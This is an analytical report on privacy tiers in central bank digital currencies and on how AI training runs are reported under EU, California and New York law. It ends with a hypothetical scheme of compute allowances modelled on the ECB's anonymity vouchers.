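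### One allowance per person

Like the vouchers, all of these limits fail if Alice can enrol twice. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Nardelli and colleagues warn that budgets and limits are vulnerable to it unless the system ties them to an identity.

Cryptography alone can't ensure that each person has only one account. When Alice enrols in PayOff, her device picks a secret key and derives an identifier from it, and the central bank checks that the identifier isn't already in its register. This stops her from registering the same key twice, but she could choose a second key and get a different identifier, so someone must also verify that she isn't already a user. Paxpay likewise relies on an authority that registers each user and gives them one compliance coin. UTT, which went through a test pilot with Israel's central bank, has a monthly limit that Tomescu says on his blog,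 alinush, assumes a reliable way to prove that each account belongs to a different person.

Users can still have several accounts if the system counts them together. AQQUA lets a person use many keys, and an audit covers all of that person's accounts. However, a registration authority holds a list that connects names to keys, which is more sensitive than a list of who has enrolled.

Limiting each person to one enrollment is manageable because people can't duplicate themselves, and most states already register births and issue identity documents. A person with two nationalities may have two passports, and criminals can borrow or buy other people's identities. But each extra allowance requires another real person or a convincing forgery, and both cost money and increase the risk of getting caught.

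Limits are harder to enforce on companies because one person can set up several, as the Council noted about the digital euro. An identity check wouldn't catch this, since each new company would be enrolling for the first time. The authority would need to know who controls each company and have a rule for adding together the totals of companies controlled by the same person.

Such a rule is hard to write. If Alice owns all of two companies, they should obviously share one allowance. If she owns 40% of a third company and four strangers own the rest, it is less clear whether its spending should count toward her allowance, theirs or nobody's. Owners can also conceal their stakes by holding them through relatives or through companies in countries that don't disclose ownership.

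Unlike people, companies also merge, split up and are sold. If two companies merge in the middle of the month after using 70 and 60 of their separate allowances of 100, the combined company has used 130 without breaking any rule. If one company splits in two, the authority has to decide whether both halves inherit the old total, share it, or start from zero. Starting from zero would be the easiest to administer, but then a company could renew its allowance by splitting.

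## How privacy tiers fared in currencies that were launched or piloted

The private allowances described above exist mostly in papers and prototypes. Currencies that the public can already use have simpler tiers, in which people who provide less proof of identity have lower spending limits. Nijsse and Pinto compared 20 CBDC projects and concluded that central banks include strong privacy in their proposals but not in the currencies they launch.

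### Twenty currencies at different stages

Nijsse and Pinto used 67 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2023 to define privacy and list the techniques that could provide it. They then searched central bank reports, legislation and other documents, some as recent as 2026, for signs of these techniques in the 20 projects. Seven of the currencies had launched, six were in pilots, and seven were prototypes or research.

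Five of the seven early projects offered some anonymity or left the option open. Of the 13 launched or piloted currencies, only China's and Kazakhstan's were advertised as allowing anonymous payments, and neither central bank has published how these payments work. Most of the others relied on ordinary encryption and digital signatures, which keep outsiders from reading or altering the data but don't hide it from the operator.

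These figures mostly compare different currencies, and rarely the same currency before and after launch. Jamaica's currency offers no anonymity, for example, but that doesn't show that an earlier design did. The two projects that most clearly lost their privacy techniques, the digital euro (which dropped the vouchers) and Brazil's Drex, have not launched.

Nijsse and Pinto acknowledge other limits. They could assess only what central banks disclose, so they may have missed both protections and surveillance. One author classified each paper and the other reviewed the result, but they calculated no inter-coder reliability statistic, which measures how often two people classify the same material the same way. This weakens counts such as the 33 papers that don't define privacy, but it matters less for their explanation of why privacy gets lost, which rests on the case studies. They also haven't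 tested their own privacy framework in a working currency.

### Four classes of wallet in China

China's e-CNY, in use since 2019, is the largest of the launched currencies. Its wallets come in four classes, and according to CnTechPost (2021), the limits on payments and balances rise with the strength of the identity check. Forkast and Caixin Global (2021) reported these limits for two of the classes:

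| | Most anonymous class | Second-highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | A mobile phone number | Valid ID and a linked bank account |
| Single payment | 2,000 yuan | 50,000 yuan |
| Payments per day | 5,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan |
| Balance | 10,000 yuan | 500,000 yuan |

These limits come from press reports in June 2021, and the People's Bank of China may have changed them since. Nijsse and Pinto describe private payments as those under 10,000 yuan, but they may have mistaken the balance limit for a payment limit.

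The daily limit makes splitting harder, since a third payment of 2,000 yuan from a phone-number wallet would take the day's total above 5,000.

Most of the money probably moves through the better-identified wallets. By the end of November 2025, users had made 3.48 billion payments worth 16.7 trillion yuan. If phone-number wallets were still limited to 2,000 yuan per payment, as in 2021, payments within that limit could have totaled at most about 7 trillion yuan. At least 9.7 trillion yuan, or 58% of the total, would then have come from payments too large for those wallets.

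### What managed anonymity leaves visible

The People's Bank calls its approach "managed anonymity", which it sums up as anonymity for small payments and traceability for large ones. DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates and explains Chinese technology policy, notes that "controllable" is closer to the Chinese term than "managed". Mu Changchun, head of the bank's digital currency research institute, said in March 2021 that complete anonymity was impractical. He said the currency would not launch unless it met the requirements against money laundering, terrorist financing and tax evasion.

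The system gives customers some protection from shops, since online platforms receive their payment information in encrypted form. Its protection from the central bank is much less clear. Nijsse and Pinto could not establish who has access to the transaction data or how the anonymity works technically. But they report that the People's Bank can deactivate wallets and that even offline payments between two devices are reversible, which requires someone to know which wallets were involved.

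A phone-number wallet is therefore probably pseudonymous to the central bank, in Project Tourbillon's sense of the word. The phone company usually knows who owns the number, so an authority that can demand its records can find the name. Researchers at University College London have also questioned whether the small wallets are anonymous, according to Central Banking's *Digital yuan project should rethink anonymity, paper urges*. They want users to have full control of their wallets.

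In a 2022 article quoted by the South China Morning Post, Mu himself wrote that managed anonymity required stronger legislation. Laws about access to small payments would matter less if the technology kept the central bank from reading them.

### Smaller identity checks in the Bahamas and Nigeria

The Bahamian Sand Dollar, launched in 2020, requires no KYC check for transactions under 500 Bahamian dollars, up to 1,500 a month, according to Nijsse and Pinto. The monthly cap resembles the ECB's voucher allotment, but the Sand Dollar has no technique for hiding what users do. The operator can add up each wallet's payments, so it gets the record of spending that the vouchers were meant to avoid.

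Nigeria's eNaira, launched in 2021, also has reduced KYC checks for its lowest tier. But Nijsse and Pinto point out that it is linked to individual bank accounts, so it neither helps people without an account nor provides the privacy of cash. Reduced checks on the wallet don't make customers anonymous to a bank that has already identified them.

In both countries, the lower tier requires less identity checking at enrolment but does not change how payments are monitored. That may help people who have no passport, but it does little to keep purchases private.

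Neither currency has become popular. Only 2.5 million Bahamian dollars' worth of the Sand Dollar is in circulation. Nijsse and Pinto see a pattern in which currencies launched without privacy struggle to find users, but they also give other explanations. Few Bahamian shops accept the Sand Dollar, and the public knows little about it. Nigerians distrust the government's monetary system and have plenty of private alternatives. In China, most people find Alipay and WeChat Pay more convenient, although privacy worries also play a part. Low adoption is therefore weak evidence of how much people would value a private tier that worked.

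### Brazil's test of hidden transactions

Brazil's central bank tested cryptography that could hide transactions even from the central bank. Its project, Drex, was only partly a CBDC in the sense used here, because banks would have paid each other in digital central bank money while the public would have held digital tokens that represented ordinary bank deposits. The first phase of the pilot, which ended in October 2024, simulated the life of a government bond from issue to repayment.

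The Central Bank of Brazil's report on this phase, *Relatório do Piloto Drex*, lists what the bank wanted from a privacy tool. Institutions that took no part in a transfer should not see it. Each token's responsible authority, however, needed to see every transfer and balance, and to be able to take tokens out of a wallet in exceptional cases defined by law, regulation or contract. The central bank was the authority for its own money, and each commercial bank for its customers' deposit tokens.

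Anonymous Zether, a tool developed by JPMorgan and Consensys, encrypts balances so that software can add and subtract amounts without decrypting them. Each transfer also includes decoys, uninvolved accounts whose balances change by zero. Because the amounts are encrypted, observers can't tell the decoys from the real payer and payee, so together they form an anonymity set. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the payer has enough money and that the amounts balance.

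The proof fails if the payer's balance changes before the system has checked the proof, for example because another payment arrives. Zether therefore freezes all balances for a fixed period and updates them at the end. The pilot used periods of six seconds for simple transfers and 60 seconds for exchanging bonds for money. An exchange took four messages, which all had to fall within one period. Two banks could run out of time if the period was already well under way when they began, and the participants reported many failures.

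Zether hid transfers from the other banks, as intended, but also from the central bank, which could not follow them, find out which wallet held a token, or freeze part of a balance. If a user's key was lost, the money was lost too. Gomes (2025), speaking as the central bank's deputy governor in *Emerging technologies, lessons from Pix and Drex, and future perspectives*, said that Zether "did not guarantee full disclosure to regulators and other authorities".

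Rayls, developed by the company Parfin, gives each institution a ledger that only it can read. To send a token to another institution, the system destroys it on the sender's ledger, posts evidence of this on a shared chain, and creates a new token on the receiver's ledger. An outside auditor can detect cheating, such as spending a token twice, but only after the transaction has gone through.

According to Gomes, Drex could process 150 transactions per second without a privacy tool and fewer than 10 with Rayls, while Brazil's existing interbank settlement system processes 300. The central bank reports 125 per second for Drex without privacy, based on exploratory tests in which it did not try to find the maximum, and says that the scalability of Rayls was outside the scope of this phase. The drop in speed is therefore a rough measure of an early version that nobody had tried to make faster.

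The report shows that Rayls and Starlight, a tool from the accounting firm EY, failed on visibility, as Zether did. Nijsse and Pinto attribute that failure only to Zether and treat Rayls as having failed on speed. The tested version of Rayls had no controls for the authority, but a later version could add them. Zether's problem is harder to fix because it relies on users' keys to keep everyone else out.

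Brazil's pilot didn't test the private counters used in designs such as UTT and PayOff, but these would have failed the same requirement. Brazil wanted the authority to see every transfer, however small, so there was no private tier.

The second phase of Drex turned to business uses, and in 2025 the central bank decided to switch off the blockchain platform. Folha de Pernambuco's *Banco Central decide desligar plataforma blockchain do Drex* reports that the platform had not met the bank's standards for privacy and security, and that the technology for a third phase was undecided. Ledger Insights' *Brazil’s DREX CBDC project pivots away from blockchain, tokenization* describes the remaining project as a way to track claims on assets used as collateral. In September 2026, Drex was still unavailable to the public and had no launch date (Araujo, 2026, *Drex em 2026*).

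### Four reasons why privacy gets lost

Nijsse and Pinto give four causes for the gap between research and launch.

**Regulatory visibility.** Authorities have legal duties that require them to see transactions. Zether, for example, failed in Brazil because it hid transactions so well. Nijsse and Pinto think techniques with a built-in channel for supervisors are more likely to succeed.

**Computation.** Private payments take more computation than ordinary ones, as the slowdown with Rayls suggests. Nijsse and Pinto also cite a Bank of Canada assessment that found the strongest techniques unproven at the scale of retail payments. But the extra computation can't explain every case, since no central bank has adopted Tourbillon's ordinary blind signatures either, and they handled more than 2,000 payments per second.

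In a two-tier system, commercial banks are responsible for protecting customers' data and watching for crime, but they can't be held responsible for monitoring transactions that no one can read. The Bank of England avoids this problem by planning a digital pound that is private but not anonymous, with identity checks for every user.

Institutional incentives make privacy easy to cut when money or time runs short. A central bank or commercial bank suffers directly if oversight fails, through fines, fraud losses or international sanctions, while the harm from weak privacy is spread over millions of citizens who have no say in the design. Nijsse and Pinto give no example of this, but the Drex pilot fits. The central bank asked the participating institutions what they thought of each tool, and some called the authority's lack of visibility under Zether a major problem. The consultation did not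 include the people whose transactions the tool would have hidden.

According to Nijsse and Pinto, a technique that fails on any one of these counts doesn't reach launch. That is a strong claim to base on so few abandoned projects, especially since one, Drex, supplies most of the evidence for two of the causes. The causes also overlap, because a bank that fears liability will ask for visibility and may call this a legal requirement.

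### Privacy by promise and privacy by construction

Privacy by promise means someone holds the data and a rule restricts who may look at it. Privacy by construction means the system never collects the data, or never holds it in a form the operator can read.

Brazil's central bank considered a pure version of privacy by promise, which it called privacy by access control. Only the authorities would have had access to the blockchain, and banks would have received the data they needed through an interface. This would have met the demand for visibility without new cryptography. The central bank rejected it for the pilot because it wanted a decentralised network. From the outside, China's managed anonymity also appears to work by promise.

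A single currency can protect privacy both through rules and by not recording data. The planned digital euro relies largely on rules to protect the privacy of online payments, while its offline payments leave no record at a bank. The Sand Dollar's lower tier never collects a verified name, but it does not hide the payments.

As with the digital euro's two channels, the difference matters most if a later government changes the rules, because it can open only records that were kept. Privacy by construction is also easier to check, because outsiders can examine a published design, whereas only an insider can see whether officials obey an access rule. But few central banks let outsiders examine their designs. Nijsse and Pinto found publicly accessible source code for only two of the 20 projects, Drex and the Boston Fed's Project Hamilton.

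Problems are easier to fix, however, when privacy rests on a promise rather than on cryptography. An authority with access to the records can return stolen money, reopen an old case, or relax the rule if it proves too strict. With Zether, the central bank could not help a user who had lost a key.

PEReDi is a compromise in which the data exists, but no single official can breach users' privacy. Secure enclaves are another compromise, but Brazil decided against testing them, partly because a manufacturer's keys could leak without detection.

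### Which causes are specific to money

Liability and institutional incentives work against privacy in any monitoring system, not only in currencies. Any firm that has to monitor its customers for a regulator will want records to prove that it did, and an authority that is blamed for missed cases will prefer to see more than it needs. These incentives could be weaker where the people being monitored are few and powerful, because they can defend their privacy in a way that millions of shoppers can't.

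The demand for visibility also extends beyond assets, but part of what Brazil required applies only to them. An authority that wants to freeze a balance or seize a token needs continuous control over every wallet. An authority that only wants to know about certain events could rely on a report when they happen.

The computing power required depends on the number of records and how quickly people need them. A national currency has to handle thousands of payments every second. A proof that takes an hour would be too slow for buying bread, but acceptable for a filing that a company makes a few times a year.

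## What reports on AI training runs contain today and who files them

As of December 2026, companies that train very large AI models must file reports mainly under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act will add more duties on 1 January 2027. All three laws place these duties on the model's developer. None requires compute providers to report on their customers, so the know-your-customer rules proposed by Microsoft and by Egan and Heim are not part of these laws.

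### Notifying the European Commission

Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when the total compute used to train a general-purpose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold is among the most capable and poses a "systemic risk". (The Act calls the developer a "provider", which doesn't mean a compute provider.) The duty is in the European Commission's *Article 52*, an online copy of the Act's text as of 27 July 2026. This text includes the changes made by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which left the duty in place.

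The developer has two weeks to report once the model meets the threshold or the developer knows that it will. In practice, the developer often knows before training starts. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) reasons that companies can estimate the total computing power for a large run beforehand because they reserve it well ahead of time. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep counting, because later fine-tuning adds to the total.

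The earlier example run, with 10,000 chips for 90 days, came to about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It would pass the threshold after about 29 days, but the developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of estimating the total.

Under the guidelines, the notification should give the amount of compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explain how the developer estimated it. The guidelines do not list the location of the chips or the name of the compute provider as items to include.

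A developer can also argue that its model is not among the most capable and should be exempt from the stricter rules. The Commission strongly advises developers who do this to describe anything that affects the model's capabilities, including its architecture, number of parameters and training data. A developer that seeks an exemption may therefore reveal far more than one that accepts the classification. The stricter rules continue to apply while the Commission decides.

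Some developers must keep records even if training takes less than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Developers in this middle tier must document the computing resources and energy used, among other things, but they have to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office only on request. Some open-source models are exempt.

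The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. Article 52 doesn't specify when a model must be added to the list, so it is unclear whether competitors could learn about a training run before the model's release. The Commission can add models that nobody reported, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines.

The rules also leave gaps. They cover developers that place a model on the EU market, so a run whose results never reach that market need not be reported. Training split between companies may also go unreported. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unrelated company buys it and adds another 2 × 10²⁴. The total exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. But according to the FAQ, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. The second company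 uses 22%, so it seems neither company would have to notify the Commission. If the Commission learned of the model, it could still classify it as a systemic risk on its own initiative.

### Registering developers in California and New York

California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European one, so the example run would fall well below it. The law has applied since January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Operations used for fine-tuning count toward the total. The strictest duties apply to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliated companies have annual revenues above $500 million.

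When a developer releases a model above California's threshold, it must publish a transparency report with its contact details, the release date, the supported languages, and the intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize how they assessed the risk of a catastrophe. The report doesn't have to include a compute figure. Readers might infer that the training took more than 10²⁶ operations, but they can't be sure, because the developer may put the information in a longer document about the model, and many companies also publish such documents for smaller models.

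Developers send some information only to the state of California, in reports that are exempt from public records requests. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Developers of any size must report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

New York has copied most of this. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026 and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same compute and revenue thresholds but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

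New York also requires large developers to register. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. This resembles banks' duty to identify the ultimate owners of corporate clients, and the regulator also supervises banks.

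The state will publish the names of the companies that have registered. The statement each company files describes the company but not its training runs. However many models a developer trains, it renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company covered.

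| Duty | Who files | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Can the developer's name stay hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | Developer | 10²⁵ FLOP, reached or expected | Compute used and method of estimation | European Commission | Not from the Commission |
| EU technical documentation | Developer | A request from the AI Office | Design, training, compute and energy | AI Office | No |
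| Transparency report (California, New York) | Developer | Release of a model above 10²⁶ operations | Uses and restrictions, plus risk summaries from large developers | The public | No |
| Internal risk summary (California, New York) | Large developer | Usually every three months | Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | State office | Only from the public |
| Incident report (California, New York) | Developer | A critical safety incident | Date, short description and reason for reporting | State office | Only from the public |
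| Disclosure statement (New York) | Large developer | Developing, deploying or operating a model above 10²⁶ operations in the state | Names, addresses, owners and contacts | State office | No, the state publishes it |

### The lapsed federal rules

US federal policy briefly came closer to requiring reports on the runs themselves. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Heim and colleagues, developers had to tell the Department of Commerce about such runs, including the total compute, their security measures and the results of safety tests. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second had to report the clusters' location and computing power. A cluster at that threshold could reach 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days at full speed.

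In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed rules for the other part of the order, which required compute providers to identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs. US cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small. The proposal did not cover US customers, and developers would have reported their own runs.

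The developers' duty to report lost its basis when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The proposal for cloud companies appears never to have become a final rule, and no federal duty to report training runs appears to have replaced either of them. The California and New York laws both allow the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports, if one is adopted.

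### Is there any privacy above the threshold?

Every duty applies to a particular developer, so the authority knows from the start who is reporting. A company cannot report a large run under a pseudonym and identify itself later if a problem arises. Developers can be anonymous only in the information that authorities pass on. California and New York, for example, will publish yearly statistics on incidents without naming the developers.

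Incident reports from members of the public come closest to being anonymous. Both states require a form that collects the date, a description and the reason the incident qualifies, and neither law lists the sender's name as required. This does little to keep a developer anonymous, because a useful description would usually identify the model.

Neither state requires developers to announce a training run. Suppose a start-up with revenues of $200 million trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and uses it only internally. The start-up is too small to have to register in New York or file quarterly summaries, and it does not need a transparency report because it has not released the model. Unless there is an incident, it has nothing to file in either state. A large developer would have to register in New York and describe in general terms how it handles risks, but it would not have to disclose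 the run.

The two states therefore have a private tier above their threshold, probably unintentionally, that conceals the training run but not the company. The EU asks for the size of the run and gives the developer some privacy from the public but none from the Commission.

These laws also rely on developers to count their own compute. Nobody else has to confirm the figure, and neither state receives it. Each year, California's Department of Technology must consider whether to update the legal definitions, and the factors it must take into account include whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered.

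### What a compute provider can see

A compute provider could supply such verification, because it already collects much of the relevant data. Heim and colleagues compared the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them. They divide the data roughly as follows:

| Data | What it can show | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses and login times | Who the customer is | Yes, much of it |
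| Number and type of chips rented, and hours of use | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly, if at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Which machines are working together, and on what kind of task | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| Activity of the processors and memory inside each server | How much calculation took place | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
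| Code, training data and settings | What the customer is building | The provider cannot normally see it |

Providers need billing data to charge customers, and they use power and traffic data to keep the machines running. Only some collect data from inside the servers. A provider may be unable to do this if the customer rents "bare metal", machines on which the customer controls all the software. The provider still runs the network, so it can see how much data moves between the machines.

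Suppose each of the 10,000 chips in the example has a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Running at full speed for 90 days, they could perform about 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone with only the billing data could therefore rule out a run above California's threshold of 10²⁶ on this hardware. They could not tell whether the customer had passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, because the chips might have been idle most of the time.

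Measurements of chip activity give a tighter estimate. If the chips averaged 40% of their top speed, they performed 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in total. Like a bill, this total may include tests and work on other models, so it is only an upper limit for the training run. The provider can measure the total more easily than it can divide it among the customer's projects.

### Telling a training run from other work

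Large training runs have a recognisable pattern of chip use and network traffic. Heim and colleagues expected a typical run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate. The chips would exchange data with each other in regular patterns but communicate little with the internet. A model that serves the public has to receive questions and send answers over the internet, and its workload rises and falls with demand.

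Software can learn to recognise such patterns. One classifier reached 95% accuracy on a public dataset of more than 3,000 workloads from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing system. Other researchers got similar results for scientific computing, some using only power consumption data.

These results are weaker evidence about large training runs than the accuracy suggests. The 95% was for telling ten types of AI model apart, not for telling training from everyday use. Heim and colleagues add that the researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, on a few types of hardware and with more uniform software than real customers would use.

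They also warn that an error rate of 5% may be too high if an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Suppose a provider hosts 20,000 AI workloads, ten of which are large training runs. A classifier that wrongly flagged 5% of the others would raise about 1,000 false alarms. The provider could avoid most of these by first excluding workloads that use too few chips to matter. If only 40 workloads remained, the same error rate would produce one or two false alarms, and an employee could call those customers.

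Heim and colleagues propose that the provider identify any customer who asks for enough hardware to train a leading model, and that the customer declare what the hardware is for. An automatic classifier would then check the declaration, and staff would investigate doubtful cases. Having a declaration to check makes classification easier, because the classifier only has to detect when one looks wrong.

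A customer who wants to deceive the provider is harder to catch. They could add artificial internet traffic, use memory inefficiently, or represent numbers in unusual ways. Each trick slows training and raises its cost, which may be a strong deterrent when a run costs tens of millions of dollars. But the deterrent weakens as models become more valuable. The patterns also change when honest developers adopt new methods, so a classifier trained on runs from 2024 may not recognise those from 2026.

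Secure enclaves might eventually let providers check details that they cannot verify today, such as which data was used to train a model. Nvidia's H100 chip has one, and a customer could use it to prove a single fact, such as that a run stayed below a certain size, while keeping everything else secret. When Heim and colleagues wrote, several organisations were developing software for such proofs, but nobody had fully tested it in commercial use. They also found less work on proving facts about training than about finished models. One method for verifying training data required the customer to show sensitive data to the verifier, which gives up much of the secrecy these proofs are meant to protect.

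### Three things a customer may want to hide

A compute customer can have three kinds of secret: its identity, the existence and size of a run, and the content of the work.

The compute provider has to know whom to bill, although a customer could hide its identity behind a subsidiary or a reseller. A well-known AI company has little to hide, since people already assume it is training models. Anonymity matters more to a government agency or to a company that has not revealed that it is working on AI.

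**Existence and size.** A competitor who learned that a very large run had begun could guess when the next model would appear and how much its developer was spending. The compute provider learns of the run from the order for chips. In the EU, the Commission learns of it from the developer's notification, possibly before training begins. Rounding the compute figure to two digits hides very little. Reporting only that the run was between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP would reveal less, and the Commission could still apply its threshold.

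**Content** includes the code, the training data, the model's design and the finished model. It is probably the most valuable of the three and also the best protected, because providers do not normally look at it and the reporting laws require little of it.

The size of a training run can reveal who developed the model, because few companies can afford the largest runs. An unnamed developer that reported 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have a very small anonymity set. A regulator that withheld the developer's name but published the run's exact size and date would do little to protect its identity.

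Size can also reveal content. By a common rule of thumb, training a conventional language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or part of a word in the training data. If a developer reports 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the model is known to have 200 billion parameters, the amount of training data was roughly

(2.3 × 10²⁵) ÷ (6 × 2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.9 × 10¹³ tokens,

or 19 trillion. Developers often treat this number as confidential.

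### Objections to reports from compute providers

The US proposal to identify all foreign cloud customers met resistance. Heim and colleagues cite a 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the US president. The objections were that identity checks would do little against cyberattacks, invade customers' privacy, and put American cloud companies at a disadvantage abroad.

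The usual reply to complaints about cost and privacy is that providers already hold most of the data, and share some of it with other companies to prevent fraud or even for marketing. Checking the few customers with very large orders would therefore require little new collection. This answers the complaint about cost well. It is also fairly convincing on the privacy of ordinary customers if the rule covers only large orders, but the January 2024 proposal had no such limit.

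But the reply does not address how governments might use the data. A customer has less to fear from a bill in a company's accounts than from the same bill in a government database. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts, and that Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services. A foreign developer could reasonably worry that a report written for safety would end up with an intelligence agency.

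European privacy law may add to the difficulty. The EU's highest court has struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States, and privacy groups announced a challenge to the third. The law protects company data less, but reports would probably name some employees or owners. Heim and colleagues suggest that a US cloud company could report a customer from an allied country to that country's government, which might share some of the information with the US government.

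More detailed monitoring would weaken the claim that nothing new is being collected, because not every provider records what happens inside its servers. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some of these measurements could expose details of the customer's data. Billing records are much less likely to do so, but they are less precise.

Heim and colleagues suggest a way to limit what the government receives. The developer would report its own run, and the provider would contact the authorities only if it had good reason to suspect a violation. Before supplying enough chips for a reportable run, the provider could ask for proof that the developer had notified the government. This would reveal to the provider that the developer was planning a large run, but it could infer nearly as much from the chip order.

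## A private allowance for computing: a worked example

A government could adapt the ECB's anonymity vouchers to have compute providers report their large customers without keeping a file on every small one. Each verified customer would get a monthly allowance of computing. Providers would report all use but name the customer only for use beyond the allowance. This scheme and its numbers are hypothetical, but the arithmetic shows which voucher rules would still work for computing and which would need to change.

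### Who would do what

| Voucher prototype | Compute scheme |
|---|---|
| Payer | Compute customer |
| Payer's intermediary, which knows the payer's name | Compute provider, which knows the customer's name |
| AML authority, which issues vouchers and checks other payments | Compute authority, which issues vouchers and receives named reports |
| Notary, which tracks spent coins | Register of used vouchers |
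| One voucher per unit of currency | One voucher per 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Same allotment for every user, whatever their balance | Same allotment for every customer, whatever their size |
| Vouchers expire, and users cannot transfer them | The same |
| Payee and payee's intermediary | No counterpart |
| Central bank | No counterpart |

The compute version has no central bank because nobody issues computing power. The lack of a payee matters more, because in the prototype Bob's intermediary confirmed that Alice's vouchers covered the payment. A compute provider would make the sale and count the vouchers itself, and it might overlook a shortfall to keep a good customer. The register would show whether someone had used a voucher twice, but not whether a provider had left chip-hours out, so the authority would have to audit providers.

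The allowance would hide a customer's use from the authority but not from the provider that sends the bill. As with the original vouchers, the authority also must not see whose vouchers the register cancels, or it could add up each customer's total. The hidden running totals in designs such as PayOff could prevent that.

Every customer who wanted an allowance would have to prove their identity, even to rent a single chip. Egan and Heim suggest something similar for the US, with light identity checks for all cloud customers and thorough ones only for those near the frontier.

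### Seventy thousand chip-hours a month

A chip with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second that averages 40% of that speed performs

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

in an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, therefore takes about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly 32,000 chips for 90 days.

Suppose the monthly allowance is 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of that run's compute. That is about 70,000 chip-hours, enough to keep 97 chips running all month. Each customer would get 10,000 vouchers, with each voucher good for about seven chip-hours.

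Alice now has a start-up, which trains a speech model on 40 chips throughout April. This takes 28,800 chip-hours and about 4,150 vouchers. The start-up's line in the provider's monthly report gives only the amount of computing. The line has no pseudonym, so the authority can't connect it to the start-up's line for May.

The start-up also wants 400 chips for ten days. That job needs about 13,800 vouchers, and only 5,850 are left, so the provider reports the whole job under the company's name. The provider could instead report only the part that the remaining vouchers don't cover. But if customers always had to use up their vouchers first, the authority could calculate each customer's total use by adding the allowance to the reported figure.

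Chip-hours don't measure how much of their capacity the chips used, so the scheme needs a fixed conversion rate. If the provider assumed that every chip ran at top speed, the allowance would shrink from 97 chips to about 39. Assuming 40% of top speed would let customers with unusually efficient software do some extra computing. Either rate would be better than measuring the chips' actual activity, which would require the provider to collect more data about the customer's work.

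An allowance of 10²³ FLOP falls between the thresholds set by other proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international agreements on AI. Three of them would require a licence or monitoring for training runs once they reach a set size, which is 10²² FLOP in one proposal and 10²⁵ in the other two. The strictest would also monitor any cluster of 16 H100 chips, which are about as fast as the chips in this example.

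### What each voucher rule contributes

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use up 1,000 monthly allowances. A single customer would need 83 years to collect them, so to finish within three months without a named report, a developer would have to divide the run among 334 customers. The number drops quickly without the voucher rules:

| Rules in force | Customers needed for 10²⁵ FLOP | Customers needed for 10²⁶ FLOP |
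|---|---|---|
| Expiry and a common count across providers | 34 | 334 |
| Expiry only, with an allowance at each of ten providers | 4 | 34 |
| Common count only, with three years of saved allowances | 3 | 28 |
| Neither | 1 | 3 |

**Expiry** keeps customers from saving up allowances. If vouchers lasted three years, each customer could bring 36 allowances to the run instead of three. Customers could still use two allowances in quick succession around the end of a month, but this matters less than it does for cash, because two allowances are only 0.2% of the run.

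A count shared across providers keeps customers from getting a new allowance at each one. Egan and Heim would have providers share customer information, but they warn that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors. They find some reassurance in the antitrust authorities' view that companies may share information about cyberattacks. Vouchers would avoid much of the problem, because providers wouldn't need to see each other's customer lists. The authority would issue each customer one set of vouchers, which any provider could accept after checking the register to confirm they were unused.

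**The ban on transfers** means that each part of the run has to take place in a different customer's account, and someone has to combine the parts into one model. If customers could sell vouchers, the run would need just as many allowances, but one developer could buy 333 other customers' allowances and train the model in its own account, as one ordinary job. Egan and Heim point out that developers prefer one large cluster with fast connections over separate groups of chips, so splitting the run across accounts would probably make it slower and more expensive.

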